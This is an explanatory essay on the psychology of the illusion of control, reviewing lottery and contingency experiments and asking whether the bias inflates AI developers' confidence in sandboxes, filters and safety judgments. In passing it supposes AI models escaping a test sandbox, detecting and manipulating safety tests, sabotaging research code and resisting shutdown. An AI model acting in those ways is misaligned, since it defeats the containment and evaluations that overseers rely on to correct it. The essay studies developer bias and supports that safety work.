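# The illusion of control and AI developers' judgments of safety

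## What the illusion of control is and why it might affect AI developers

The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's influence over an outcome. The psychologist Ellen Langer named it in 1975, after experiments in which people treated lotteries and card draws somewhat like games of skill. Psychologists have since studied it in students, gamblers and financial traders, and some writers on AI risk expect to find it in the people who build AI systems. A company that trains a powerful model has to decide repeatedly whether it has the model under control. If the people making that decision overestimate their influence, they will test and release systems that are less safe than they think.

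One such decision arises when a team tests whether a new model can break into computers. The team gives the model practice targets inside a sandbox, a test environment with no connection to the internet. Before the test starts, somebody has to judge that the sandbox is isolated enough, which means that the firewall rules work, no forgotten password opens a way out, and staff would notice an escape attempt in time to stop it. The team wrote the rules, picked the monitoring tools and has run dozens of earlier tests in the same sandbox. Some of this work does make the sandbox safer. But does it also make the team more confident than it should be, and do experiments on lottery tickets and coin flips give any reason to think so?

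### Influence and chance of success

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting "a personal success probability inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She predicted that four features of skilled tasks, called skill cues (competition, choice, familiarity and involvement), would make people too confident in situations where chance alone determines the outcome.

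Langer's definition of the illusion of control concerns the chance of success, but a person can judge that chance correctly and still overestimate their control. Suppose a team runs its model 200 times in a sandbox with firewall rules, and the model never reaches the outside world. The team then runs it 200 times in a decoy network without those rules, and the model gets out four times. A team member could correctly expect the model to stay inside on the next sandbox run, yet wrongly credit the firewall for all 200 successes, when the model would have stayed inside in about 196 of those runs anyway. This mistake does no harm until a later model tries to get out more often. Psychologists call the difference an action makes its contingency, which is the probability of the outcome with the action minus the probability without it. The firewall's contingency here is 100% minus 98%, or two percentage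 points.

Presson (1997), in *The multidimensionality of illusory judgments*, pointed out that Langer never asked her participants how much control they thought they had. Langer inferred it from behavior such as the price people wanted for a lottery ticket, and she compared groups with each other rather than with the true odds. Presson then gave 91 undergraduates three tasks from earlier research. They judged whether pressing a key turned on a light, predicted coin flips, and tried to steer a die by concentrating on it. The light came on in 75% of trials whether or not anyone pressed the key. How much students overestimated the key's effect was almost unrelated to their other answers (correlations of 0.04 to 0.08), while those other answers correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.40.

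The answers don't split cleanly between control and success, because one of the answers that correlated with each other was a direct rating of control over the die. The split may partly reflect differences between the tasks. Even so, a person prone to one of these errors may not be prone to another, and overrating a lottery ticket is weak evidence that someone will also overrate a firewall.

In *Let me take the wheel*, Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues (2017) found somewhat more agreement between measures of the illusion of control. They noted that most later studies ask people to rate either their confidence in winning or their perceived control, and that higher confidence alone does not show an illusion. They therefore tested whether people would give something up for control that had no effect. Among 78 Cambridge students, those who more often paid to spin a wheel, which could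 not improve their odds, also gave higher ratings of control in a separate button-pressing task. The term "illusion of control" now covers both overrating one's influence on an outcome and overrating one's chance of success through that influence.

### Three forms of overconfidence

The illusion of control is a form of overconfidence. Moore and Healy showed in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that researchers had used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors.

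- *Overestimation* is rating one's own performance, control or chance of success above its true level. A team believes that its filter blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and the filter blocks 90.
- *Overplacement* is wrongly rating oneself better than others. Managers call their company's safeguards the strongest in the industry, though the same attacks defeat them as often as they defeat a rival's.
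- *Overprecision* is being surer of a belief than the evidence allows. Evaluators predict a new model's test scores as ranges and say they are 90% sure of each one, but half the scores fall outside.

The illusion of control is a kind of overestimation, which is one form of overconfidence, and evidence for one form does not carry over to the others. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but place themselves below other people. A lab could therefore overestimate its safeguards while believing that its competitors have better ones. Moore and Healy also report that people mostly overestimate their control when they have little of it and tend to underestimate it when they have a lot. Developers have a great deal of control over some things and very little over others, so it is hard to make a simple prediction about how they will misjudge their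 control.

### The safety judgments a lab makes

A safety judgment is a conclusion that a system, a safeguard or a test set-up is safe enough for a stated use. AI companies make four main kinds, and the illusion of control could affect each in a different way.

| What the lab judges | Example | Where it could overrate its influence |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | The model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon | Testers assume that their prompting drew out everything the model can do |
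| Whether safeguards suffice | Attackers will rarely get past the filter | Engineers credit the filter with refusals the model would have made anyway |
| Whether containment holds | The sandbox is isolated enough for a hacking test | The team credits its firewall with the quiet runs |
| Whether the model behaves as intended | The model will not sabotage research code | Trainers assume that training instilled the aim they had in mind |

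A judgment of what a model can do is mainly about the model, so the illusion of control applies to it only indirectly. The other three judgments are largely about what the developer's own measures achieve.

Answering these questions takes judgment as well as testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sorts models into tiers by how much they could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or escape human control. Staff run evaluations, but the finding on whether a model has reached a threshold also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". To be cautious, OpenAI treats a single round of attempts to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on them, and it has counted models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

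Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of advanced models make "a strong argument" that their systems will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. The argument might draw on limits to the models' abilities, monitoring inside the company, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

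Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, a report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, when the case for going ahead rests partly on how little the model adds to existing risk. An independent third party reviews the report if the model is "highly capable" and the company has redacted a lot. Since April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log.

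People inside AI companies make most of the judgments about whether their systems are safe, but they make them in groups, with written arguments and some chance of a veto. The typical experiment on the illusion of control tests one person at a time, for small stakes, on a task that takes minutes.

### From the experiments to developers

The case for expecting the illusion in AI labs has four steps:

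1. Skill cues lead people to overrate their control over an outcome, or their chance of success.
2. AI development is full of skill cues. Engineers choose the training data and the safeguards, work with the same model for months, fix its faults by hand and race other companies.
3. Expertise and feedback do not correct the error.
4. Therefore AI developers overrate how safe and controllable their systems are.

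Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, drafted a version of this argument in 2018 for a research agenda on AI and human survival. A prospective co-author wanted it removed, and Critch published it only years later. He was concerned with AI that, once deployed, humanity could no longer stop from transforming the world. He reasoned that without a mature science for recognizing such a system, developers would rely on intuition, which has known faults. He listed the illusion of control first among the reasons they might fail to see that a system was beyond stopping.

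Critch named other biases that could make developers trust a system's goals too readily. One is the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like what they encounter often; developers encounter their own model every day. Another is escalation of commitment, in which teams keep working on a failing design because of what they have already put into it. Software teams seem prone to this. A third is optimism bias, in which people expect misfortune to happen to others before it happens to them.

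His argument depends on a condition that has partly changed. Labs now run many evaluations, though they still make a holistic judgment at the end. The link he draws to the illusion of control is also weaker than it looks. Unstoppable AI is by definition a loss of control, so the bias is relevant to the subject, but this doesn't show that developers have it.

In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang cite research on financial traders to argue that the illusion of control grows stronger in stressful and competitive settings. They write that developers racing to release a product may therefore overestimate how predictable and obedient their systems are, and may evaluate them too little. They add that scientists remain susceptible despite their training. The paper is a literature review and contains no data on developers.

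Davies and Roy-Stang propose an experiment in which people would play an online game with several AI partners that follow instructions 100%, 90% and 80% of the time, then rate their control over each from 0 to 10. Ratings well above the true level would count as an illusion of control. They acknowledge that the measure would fail if an AI only pretended to obey. It would also fail if a partner did what the player wanted in 80% of rounds but would have done the same without instructions, because the player would then have no control. To detect this, the experiment would need rounds in which the player gives no instructions.

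A reader of Critch's argument replied that he had left out the most important bias, motivated reasoning, which is the habit of reaching the conclusion one wants. The reader thought its effects were very large, especially where the right answer is hard to check, but had not reviewed the research on that point. Motivated reasoning is a serious rival explanation because it could lead people at an AI company to judge a model safe even if they have no mistaken belief about their own influence. They may want the model to be safe because they want to release it, own stock in the company, or would hate to think that their work endangers anyone.

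### What would count as evidence

Developers have a great deal of control over their models. They can retrain a model, filter its output, limit what it can reach and switch it off. In a lottery, any belief in one's own influence is false, so an experimenter doesn't need to measure actual control. In poker, sports betting and stock trading, knowledge affects the result, and Clark and Wohl (2021) write in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* that people who overrate their skill at these are making an error that is not categorically "illusory". A developer is more like a poker player than a lottery player. To show that a developer has an illusion of control, researchers therefore need to measure actual control, such as how often the model misbehaves with and without a safeguard, and compare it with what the developer believed beforehand.

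The claim that skill cues inflate perceived control would be stronger if experiments showed that people exposed to a cue overestimate their true odds, not just that they give higher estimates than a comparison group. Failed replications and other explanations of the same behavior weaken it. Stefan and David's meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, found moderate to large effects, but across very mixed measures. Klusowski and colleagues, in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, found that choice alone rarely makes people feel more likely to succeed. Clark and Wohl add that people may keep a ticket they chose because they feel they own it, or because they fear the regret of trading away a winner.

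Choice, familiarity, involvement and competition are clearly present in AI labs, but it is uncertain whether they mislead developers there. An engineer who has worked on a filter for a year is more confident in it than a newcomer, and may be right to be, since a year's work usually improves a filter. Better evidence of an illusion would be a case where involvement raises confidence but leaves performance unchanged.

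Expertise and feedback probably correct the illusion of control for some judgments but not others. When attackers get past a filter, the lab often learns of its mistake quickly. Hardly anyone gets regular feedback on whether a model would resist being shut down. A lab could therefore become well calibrated about the filter (its stated probabilities would match how often the events happen) and still be badly wrong about shutdown. Studies comparing professionals who learn their results promptly with those who seldom do would provide direct evidence on this.

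Testing the conclusion about developers requires comparing the numerical predictions they made before tests with the results. A single failure is weak evidence, because a lab that correctly puts the risk of a sandbox breach at 5% should still see about one breach in twenty such tests. The conclusion would be supported if developers consistently underestimated risk, but errors of about equal size in both directions would count against it.

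Even if developers consistently overestimated safety, motivated reasoning could explain it as well as an illusion of control. To distinguish the two, a researcher could compare the people who built a safeguard with colleagues who hold the same stock, want the same release date and have seen the same test results, but did not help build it. Motivated reasoning should lead both groups to overrate the safeguard about equally, while an illusion of control should lead the builders to overrate it more.

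## Lottery experiments on choice, familiarity and involvement

The claim that skill cues make people overrate their chances goes back to six small experiments with games of pure chance, which Langer published in 1975.

### Langer's six studies

Study 1 tested the effect of competition. Thirty-six men played a card game against an opponent who was secretly working for the experimenter. Both players drew a card from an ordinary deck, the higher card won, and the men could bet up to 25 cents on each of four rounds. Some men faced a well-dressed, outgoing opponent, while others faced a shy, awkward one with a nervous twitch and a jacket that was too small. As Presson recounts, the men bet more against the awkward opponent, even though skill could not affect who drew the higher card.

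Study 2, which became the best known, tested choice. Office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven of them picked their own card, and the experimenter gave another 26 a card that matched one picked by somebody in the first group. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and asked people to name a price. According to Clark and Wohl, those who had picked their card asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others.

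In Study 3, Langer varied both choice and familiarity. The lottery had 26 tickets and one winner. Some people chose their ticket and others were given one, and each ticket showed either a letter or an unfamiliar symbol. Two days before the draw, an experimenter phoned and offered to swap the ticket for one in another lottery, where the chance of winning was 1 in 21. People were more likely to turn down this better deal if they had chosen their ticket, and also if the ticket showed a letter.

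In Study 4, Langer used an unfamiliar game of chance and varied whether people practiced first and whether they made their own moves or had a stand-in make them. In Study 5, she asked people in a racetrack lottery at different times how confident they felt. Her measures of confidence moved in the predicted direction in both studies.

Study 6 tested the effect of involvement, using a three-number lottery ticket. One group learned the numbers over successive days, and the other learned all three at once. On the day of the draw, everyone could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with an obviously higher chance of winning. Of those who had learned the numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of those who had learned them all at once.

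This last result is the hardest to explain without an illusion. Attachment to a ticket or fear of regret could make people keep it, but the people who learned their numbers gradually also said they were more confident of winning. Compared with the others, they had only had more occasions to think about the ticket. "Involvement" in this study therefore means attention over several days, unlike the physical involvement of throwing the dice oneself.

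The resale prices in Study 2 have a simpler explanation. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that people who picked a card may have liked it more because it showed their favorite player. Langer gave both groups the same cards, but only the people who chose had cards picked to suit their own taste. A football fan could therefore ask $8 for a card without believing it was any more likely to win.

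### Two meta-analyses

Other psychologists ran many variations on these studies, and two teams later pooled them in meta-analyses, which average the results of separate experiments. In 1996 Paul Presson and Victor Benassi pooled 53 experiments. They found smaller effects when researchers asked people directly how much control they had than when researchers inferred their sense of control from something else, such as a bet or a prediction.

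In 1979, Benassi, Sweeney and Drevno found the same pattern when they asked college students to concentrate on a colored die and make a chosen color land face up. Students in the conditions meant to strengthen the illusion were more confident in their performance than the others and rated their control over the die higher. The difference in confidence was larger than the difference in rated control.

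Presson suggests that asking people directly about control reminds them that chance decides the outcome, which weakens the illusion while it is being measured. But indirect measures would also show larger effects if they picked up other things, such as liking a ticket or enjoying a game. If Presson is right, a survey that asks AI developers how much control they have will understate the illusion. Under the other explanation, the larger effects in the literature are partly about something other than control.

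Stefan and David's 2013 meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, covered a range of factors that researchers thought might produce the illusion. The average effect was 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75), which is fairly large by the usual standards of psychology. If answers follow a bell curve, this means that about 73% of the people exposed to one of these factors scored above the average of those who were not.

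Stefan and David warn that the experiments measured such different things that they may involve different kinds of phenomena. An average across resale prices, bets and ratings of control need not be the true size of any one effect. A meta-analysis can also overestimate an effect if researchers publish their successes but not their failures, and several teams had trouble replicating Langer's results.

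### Choice

In early studies, Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to find Langer's effects on confidence and betting with simple coin-toss and dice games, according to Clark and Wohl. The team then tested regular gamblers, who ought to be especially prone to the illusion, but the results were still inconclusive.

In 1995 Anton Kühberger and colleagues ran four experiments to reproduce Langer's ticket study (Study 2) and related work, but all four failed. They also found no replication of Study 2 in the social psychology and decision-making literature, although most textbooks mentioned the illusion. They suspected that the few positive reports had been published while many failures had not. They allowed that the effect might be real but volatile, appearing only under some unidentified combination of conditions. Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto reported another negative result in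 their 2016 paper, *Click'n'Roll: No Evidence of Illusion of Control*.

Klusowski and colleagues say they expected a robust effect when they began. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people, nearly all of them online, and registered their plans for each experiment before collecting data. In every experiment, some people chose among equally good options, while others received one at random. The table gives the average answers from nine of these experiments.

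| Experiment | Measure | People who chose | People who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: dice lottery | Felt likelihood of winning, from 1 to 9 | 5.49 | 5.45 |
| 3: dice lottery | Amount bet | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| 6: lottery with unknown odds | Amount bet | $0.27 | $0.26 |
| 9: real chocolates | Expected satisfaction, from 1 to 9 | 6.03 | 5.94 |
| 10: numbers with equal odds | Amount bet | $0.18 | $0.18 |
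| 10: numbers with unequal odds | Amount bet | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| 12: two boxes | Estimated chance for own box | 50.9% | 49.0% |
| 13: three boxes | Estimated chance for own box | 35.6% | 32.1% |
| 14: four boxes | Estimated chance for own box | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| 15: three boxes, with a reminder of equal odds | Estimated chance for own box | 35.7% | 33.7% |

In experiments 1 to 9, choosing made no detectable difference to how likely people felt they were to win, how much they bet, or how much they expected to like a chocolate. The samples were large enough to make these null results informative. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from −0.12 to 0.16 standard deviations, far below the average effect of 0.62 in Stefan and David's meta-analysis.

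Experiment 6 is closest to the situation of a developer, who seldom knows the true odds. People either chose a number from 1 to 6 or were given one, and knew only that between one and five of the six numbers would win. Although this uncertainty left room for wishful thinking, people who chose their number bet no more than those who were given one.

Klusowski and colleagues then checked whether their measures could detect an effect of choice. In experiment 10, some people faced six numbers that each had a 35% chance of winning. For others, the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so choosers could pick the best number. Choosers bet more only when their choice improved their odds. Similarly, in experiment 11, choosing a chocolate raised expected satisfaction when the flavors were labeled but not when all the chocolates looked alike.

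A gap between choosers and non-choosers first appeared when the researchers hid a $1 prize in one of several identical boxes and asked people for the percentage chance that their box held it. Choosers' estimates were about 2 to 3.5 percentage points higher. Most people did not contribute to the gap, since 76% to 85% gave their box exactly the chance it had. The gap disappeared in the half of experiment 15 where people could only answer that their box was more likely, equally likely or less likely to win than the others.

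#### How choosing can look like an illusion

The gap could arise because choosing a box makes people trust it more, or because some people had a favorite box before they chose. Suppose 100 people each face three boxes, one of which holds a prize. Seventy of them correctly give each box a 33.3% chance. The other 30 each give their favorite box a 50% chance and the other two 25% each.

If all 100 people choose, the 30 take their favorites. The average estimate for one's own box is then

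(30 × 50% + 70 × 33.3%) / 100 = 38.3%

If the experimenter hands out the boxes at random, those 30 people get their favorite only a third of the time, so their average estimate for their own box is (50% + 25% + 25%) / 3 = 33.3%, the same as everyone else's. The choosers are on average five points more confident than the people who were assigned a box, even though choosing did not change anyone's beliefs.

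To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to ask each person about all three boxes and look at the one that person rates highest. In the example, the average for that box is 38.3% before people choose, after they choose, and after they receive a box at random. If the act of choosing added confidence, this average would be higher after a choice than in the other two cases.

Experiments 16 and 17 made this comparison, with about 600 people in each. Choosing a box did not raise people's estimates of the top-rated box's chance. In experiment 16, the estimate was 39.9% among people who had not yet chosen, 38.4% among people who had chosen, and 39.7% among people who had received a box. In experiment 17, the figures were 38.0%, 37.3% and 40.6%. Although the instructions said that all boxes had the same chance, 33% of the people who had not yet chosen in experiment 16 gave the boxes unequal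 chances, as did 26% in experiment 17.

The gap shrank to one point in experiment 16 and less than half a point in experiment 17, too little to distinguish from zero, so these experiments had little gap left to explain. They are still good evidence that choosing a box does not make people trust it more, because they tested that directly.

In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated experiment 17 with 3,064 people on a different website and dropped anyone who misunderstood the task. Of the people who had chosen a box, 22.0% gave the boxes uneven chances, compared with 22.2% of those who had received one and 20.7% of those who had done neither yet. They calculated that the data were 50 times as likely under the hypothesis that choosing a box made no difference, compared with receiving one, as under the hypothesis that it did.

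Superstition was a much better predictor. People who agreed, for example, that a person's birthday affects their destiny were more likely to give uneven chances, as were gamblers with more severe gambling problems. Simply having gambled in the past year made no difference.

Wohl and Enzle, however, found in *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) that having a choice in a game of chance made people feel personally luckier and think they were more likely to win. The three-box arithmetic could explain the higher perceived chance of winning if some players already had favorites. It's less obvious how it would make people feel personally luckier, so choice itself may have an effect in games that make people think about luck.

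Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but suspect that Klusowski and colleagues may have refuted a straw man. Real lottery players pick birthdays because they already think of those numbers as special. On this view, players already have a nearly magical belief that the game is more than chance, and choice gives them a way to act on it.

Suppose an engineer wrongly believes that one of three filters is the strongest. She is equally wrong whether she or her manager picks that filter. Letting her pick doesn't make her more overconfident, but it does mean the company uses the filter she overrates. People who pick the best-looking option also tend to overestimate it for purely statistical reasons. If a researcher found that engineers trust the safeguards they chose more than the ones they inherited, the researcher would have to know what the engineers believed before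 choosing to tell whether the choice itself increased their trust.

### Familiarity

Langer tested the effect of familiar symbols in Study 3, where people were more likely to keep tickets with letters than tickets with strange symbols. The study had only 52 participants across four groups. Bouts and Van Avermaet tested the idea again in 1992 by asking people to bet on drawing a higher card than the experimenter, using either ordinary playing cards or cards with Egyptian motifs. People bet more with the familiar cards in part of the experiment, and people who had to estimate their chances beforehand bet less.

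Chodzyńska and Polak (2020), in *Information about objective probability of a lottery and the illusion of control*, tried to reproduce the effect with 120 students in Kraków. Each student chose one of 25 cards, which showed either letters or runes, and used a slider from 0% to 100% to show how strongly they believed they would win. A computer then drew the winner. The average ratings for the two kinds of card were 30% and 31%.

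Chodzyńska and Polak thought this failure might be due to their using an incomplete set of letters. Langer had used all 26 letters of the English alphabet, and a standard deck is also a complete set, but their 25 cards left out some of the 32 Polish letters. Someone who distrusts the experimenter might worry that the winning symbol is not on the table, and a complete familiar set would remove that worry. They therefore ran a second experiment with 120 new students, using all 32 letters and 32 runes. The averages were 26% and 24%, again no real difference. About 15% of the students suspected cheating, but none of them had thought of a missing card.

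With 60 people in each group, these experiments could have missed a small effect of familiarity, but they would probably have detected one as large as the average in Stefan and David's meta-analysis. Chodzyńska and Polak mention that other researchers have published successful replications, and wonder whether Polish attitudes to lotteries or the computerized draw might explain the different results.

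The students overrated their chances of winning in both experiments. In the first, the true chance was 4%, but students who had to work this out from the number of cards rated their belief in winning at 40% on average. When the screen showed the odds, the average fell to 22%. In the second, the true chance was about 3%, and a sentence and a picture showing one winner among 32 people lowered the average from 36% to 14%.

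These results are among the few that compare people's confidence with the true odds, as Langer's definition requires, but they are hard to interpret. Asking students how much they believed in winning may measure their hope as much as their estimate of the probability. Every student also chose a card, so the results don't show that choice, or any other skill cue, caused the high figures.

The experiments also used a kind of familiarity that carries no information, since people learn nothing about a lottery from knowing the letter K. Developers do learn something from working with a model, and experiments with letters and runes cannot show whether that kind of familiarity raises their confidence faster than their knowledge.

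### Involvement

Many psychologists see involvement as an important source of the illusion. The review *Illusions of Control*, in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, lists personal involvement and familiarity among the conditions that make the illusion especially likely. Clark and Wohl note that after Langer, researchers usually took involvement to mean an action, such as throwing the dice or a ball.

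Taking an active part in a gamble might lead people to bet more because they think it improves their odds, or only because it makes the game more exciting. Frédéric Martinez, Jean-François Bonnefon and Hoskens compared these explanations in a gambling game in 2009. They concluded that active involvement led people to take more risk, but that illusory control was not the reason.

If that holds up, many older experiments that used bets to measure the illusion are open to doubt. Someone who throws the dice and then bets more may simply be enjoying it. Involvement could still be harmful at AI labs. An engineer absorbed in her project might accept a riskier test than an outsider would, even if both gave the same estimate of the risk, and a company that checked only her estimates would miss this.

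Some evidence suggests that people think differently while they play. After their failed replications, Ladouceur's team noticed in conversations with participants that many misunderstood chance. Gaboury and Ladouceur then asked experienced gamblers to say their thoughts aloud at a real slot machine and in a game of roulette. Most of the thoughts about the game were wrong or irrational. Chodzyńska and Polak cite the same researchers as finding that 90% of participants said in a neutral setting that a game was completely random, but 70% treated its results as a matter of strategy during play.

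People who can state the odds correctly when they are calm may stop taking them into account once they are playing, which could explain why single-click online experiments find so little effect. But the think-aloud method also has weaknesses. Gamblers often talk to a slot machine without believing that it can hear them, and a remark about strategy is not a probability estimate. Monson and colleagues acknowledge that their task demanded very little of people, and that choice might affect how likely people think they are to win only after longer or deeper engagement.

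A better test would have some people act while others watch the same outcomes. Psychologists have run these "yoked" experiments, mostly with tasks that last many trials.

### High stakes

Most of these games were for small sums, while an AI company may be deciding about a model worth billions of dollars. In 1990 Dunn and Wilson found that people were less prone to the illusion when the stakes were higher, and argued that higher stakes make people study the odds more carefully. Klusowski and colleagues give $0.50 and $5.00 as examples of the stakes in that study. They kept their own prizes small because of this finding, so high stakes cannot explain why they found no effect of choice.

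AI developers have far more at stake than lottery players, but that may not protect them from the illusion. Careful thought helps with a lottery because the player can calculate the odds. Without relevant evidence, even careful developers can't work out the odds that a new model will sabotage its own safety tests. Lottery players also lose money by being wrong, whereas a developer who wrongly approves a model may hardly suffer from it, at least for a while, and one who wrongly holds it back may lose the market to a competitor. High stakes of that kind could make people think harder about how to justify a release. Monson and colleagues also cite research in which higher stakes sometimes did little to reduce biases.

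### How well the bias replicates

Choice is the best-tested skill cue. Most of the evidence is against an effect, so choosing probably does not make people overrate their chances, at least in brief games where the options are equally good. The effect of familiarity is unresolved. The positive results come from small experiments, the two Polish experiments found no effect, and nobody seems to have run a test as large as the choice experiments. Involvement remains the most plausible of the three for AI developers, because Langer's Study 6 found an effect on stated confidence as well as on behavior, but it still needs a large replication that measures beliefs and bets separately. Langer's experiment with 36 card players is weak support for any claim about competing companies, and the large online experiments did not test competition.

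Critch's argument about AI developers, in *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, depends on the illusion of control being a reliable effect, but only some illusion-of-control effects replicate. The meta-analyses seem to support him, though their averages combine different measures, and the failed replications are of the best-known experiment in the field.

In 1975 Langer and Jane Roth tested the effect of early success by having people predict 30 coin flips and rigging the feedback so that everyone got 15 right. People whose correct guesses came mostly at the start rated their ability higher than those whose correct guesses came late or at random. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two replications by Eben and colleagues in 2022. Both found the effect on people's estimates of their ability, but it was smaller than expected in one,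 and the database records the other as mixed overall.

Even this effect is a difference between groups and may not involve much overestimation. Presson notes that when Langer and Roth asked people how many of the next 100 flips they would call correctly, the early winners said 54 and the other groups said 51 and 49, while chance would give 50. Sweeney, Benassi and Drevno repeated the experiment in 1980 and compared the answers with 50. The early winners' estimate was not reliably higher, while people who had done badly at first expected to get fewer than 50 right.

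Critch's premise is therefore too strong as a general claim about skill cues. On this evidence, there is little reason to expect engineers to be overconfident because their lab lets them choose their own safeguards. Early success is a more credible source of overconfidence, and it could easily happen in a lab, for instance if the first fifty attacks on a new filter all fail.

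## Repeated-trial experiments: acting often and succeeding often

An AI company usually switches on a safeguard, sees what happens that week, and leaves it on for the next. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied a task that resembles this more closely than a lottery with a single draw does. People choose whether to act on each of many trials, then rate how much difference their action made. The experimenter sets the true effect in advance, usually at zero, so a high rating is wrong. Most lottery experiments could show only that one group was more confident than another.

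### The task and the four-cell table

*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual version. A participant plays a doctor and sees 40 or 50 fictitious patients, one at a time. She decides whether to give each patient a new drug, then learns whether the patient recovered. At the end she rates the drug from 0 (no effect) to 100 (fully effective). In a passive version, the computer decides who gets the drug and she only watches.

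Every trial belongs in one of four cells, and the letters stand for the number of trials in each:

| | Good outcome | No good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | a | b |
| Action not taken | c | d |

In terms of these cells, the action's contingency (ΔP) is:

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Suppose 80 of 100 treated patients recover, and so do 80 of 100 untreated ones. ΔP is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the drug does nothing. But people tend to give the most weight to cell a, the 80 patients who took the drug and recovered, and someone who mainly remembers those patients will think the drug works.

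### Frequent success raises ratings

Jenkins and Ward, in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes* (1965), ran three of the earliest experiments of this kind. On each of 60 trials, a person chose between two responses, and one of two outcomes followed. The choice affected the outcome in some problems but not in others. People's judgments of their influence rose with the number of successful trials but were "entirely unrelated to the actual degree of contingency". This was true of both those who made the choices and those who only watched.

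In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much control they had over a light by pressing a button. When the button had no effect, students still rated their control higher the more often the light came on. Depressed students judged their lack of control more accurately than the others, a finding that became known as depressive realism.

Psychologists call the rise in ratings the outcome-density effect, and many teams have reproduced it. Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020, *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*) told 99 men to light a bulb as often as they could by choosing between two buttons, neither of which did anything. The bulb lit on 75% of trials for one group and 25% for the other. After 120 trials, the 75% group rated its control about 30 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

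In another experiment by the same team, 70 adults went on to play for shrinking prizes and could stop whenever they liked. They played about 12 more trials before quitting for every 10 points higher they rated their control. The 99 men instead entered a rigged contest that cost them money. They stayed in longer if they had often seen the bulb light, but their control ratings did not explain who stayed.

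In other conditions, people judge the effect of their actions fairly accurately. In *Rating Causal Relations* (1993), 150 college students tapped a telegraph key and rated its effect on a lamp, and their ratings came close to the true contingencies. The design may explain part of the difference from Jenkins and Ward. Students with one key could see what the lamp did when they left the key alone, but Jenkins and Ward's participants always had to choose between two responses, so they never saw what happened when they did nothing.

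When participants have no control and rate their control from 0 to 100, an average above zero is weak evidence of an illusion, because every mistake is an overestimate. A difference between groups with frequent and rare success is better evidence, because both groups use the same scale.

### Frequent action raises ratings too

People also rate a useless action as more effective when it is taken on 75% of trials than on 25%, even if success is equally common in both cases. This cause-density effect is strongest when success is also common, because the action and success then coincide most often.

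In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, people who gave a medicine to more of their fictitious patients also rated their control higher (a correlation of 0.42). Even the comparison group of people who were not pathological gamblers gave an average rating of 57, when the correct answer was 0. The correlation doesn't show which came first, since people may give a medicine more often because they already believe in it. Matute and colleagues think belief in a treatment increases its use and frequent use strengthens the belief. *Beyond mediation* (2025) supports part of this account. Among 150 psychology students, prior expectations affected judgments of control both directly and through the students' behavior.

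The loop depends on what people are trying to do. In *Illusion of Control* (1996), Helena Matute told some people to obtain an outcome and others to behave scientifically and find out how much control they had. Nothing anyone did affected the outcome. Those who tried to obtain it developed the illusion, while those who tested their control judged it accurately. People who want the outcome act on nearly every trial and so rarely fill cells c and d, whereas acting on about half the trials lets a person compare how often the outcome occurs with and without action.

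A drawback to using something can have the same effect as an instruction to test it. In one experiment that Matute and colleagues describe, a useless drug caused side effects in one group's patients but not in the other's. Participants whose patients had no side effects gave the drug more often and believed more strongly that it worked. Similarly, an AI company may learn more about a safeguard that slows its product down, because somebody will eventually ask to switch it off. An inexpensive filter that annoys nobody can stay on for years without anyone finding out what it does.

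Passivity may also explain some of the accuracy of depressed people. They press the button less often, so they see more of what happens when they don't. This explanation of depressive realism does not assume that sadness gives people special insight.

### Observers make the same error

People who are involved in a task usually act more often than those who are not, so researchers can easily mistake the effect of acting often for an effect of involvement. Ion Yarritu, Helena Matute and Miguel Vadillo separated the two effects with yoked experiments. In the first experiment, one group gave a drug to fictitious patients, and each person in a second group watched all the actions and results of one person in the first group. Both groups developed a similar illusion that the drug worked.

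Their second experiment, described on CORDIS, the European Commission's website for research results, used 100 fictitious patients, 80% of whom recovered whether or not they were treated. Half of the participants who gave the drug had seven doses for every ten patients, and the other half had three. Each knew that a partner was watching, which gave them a reason to look competent. If the illusion protected self-esteem, the people treating the patients should have shown it and their partners should not have. Instead, the number of doses made the main difference. Participants believed more strongly in the drug when it was given more often, whether they gave it themselves or only watched.

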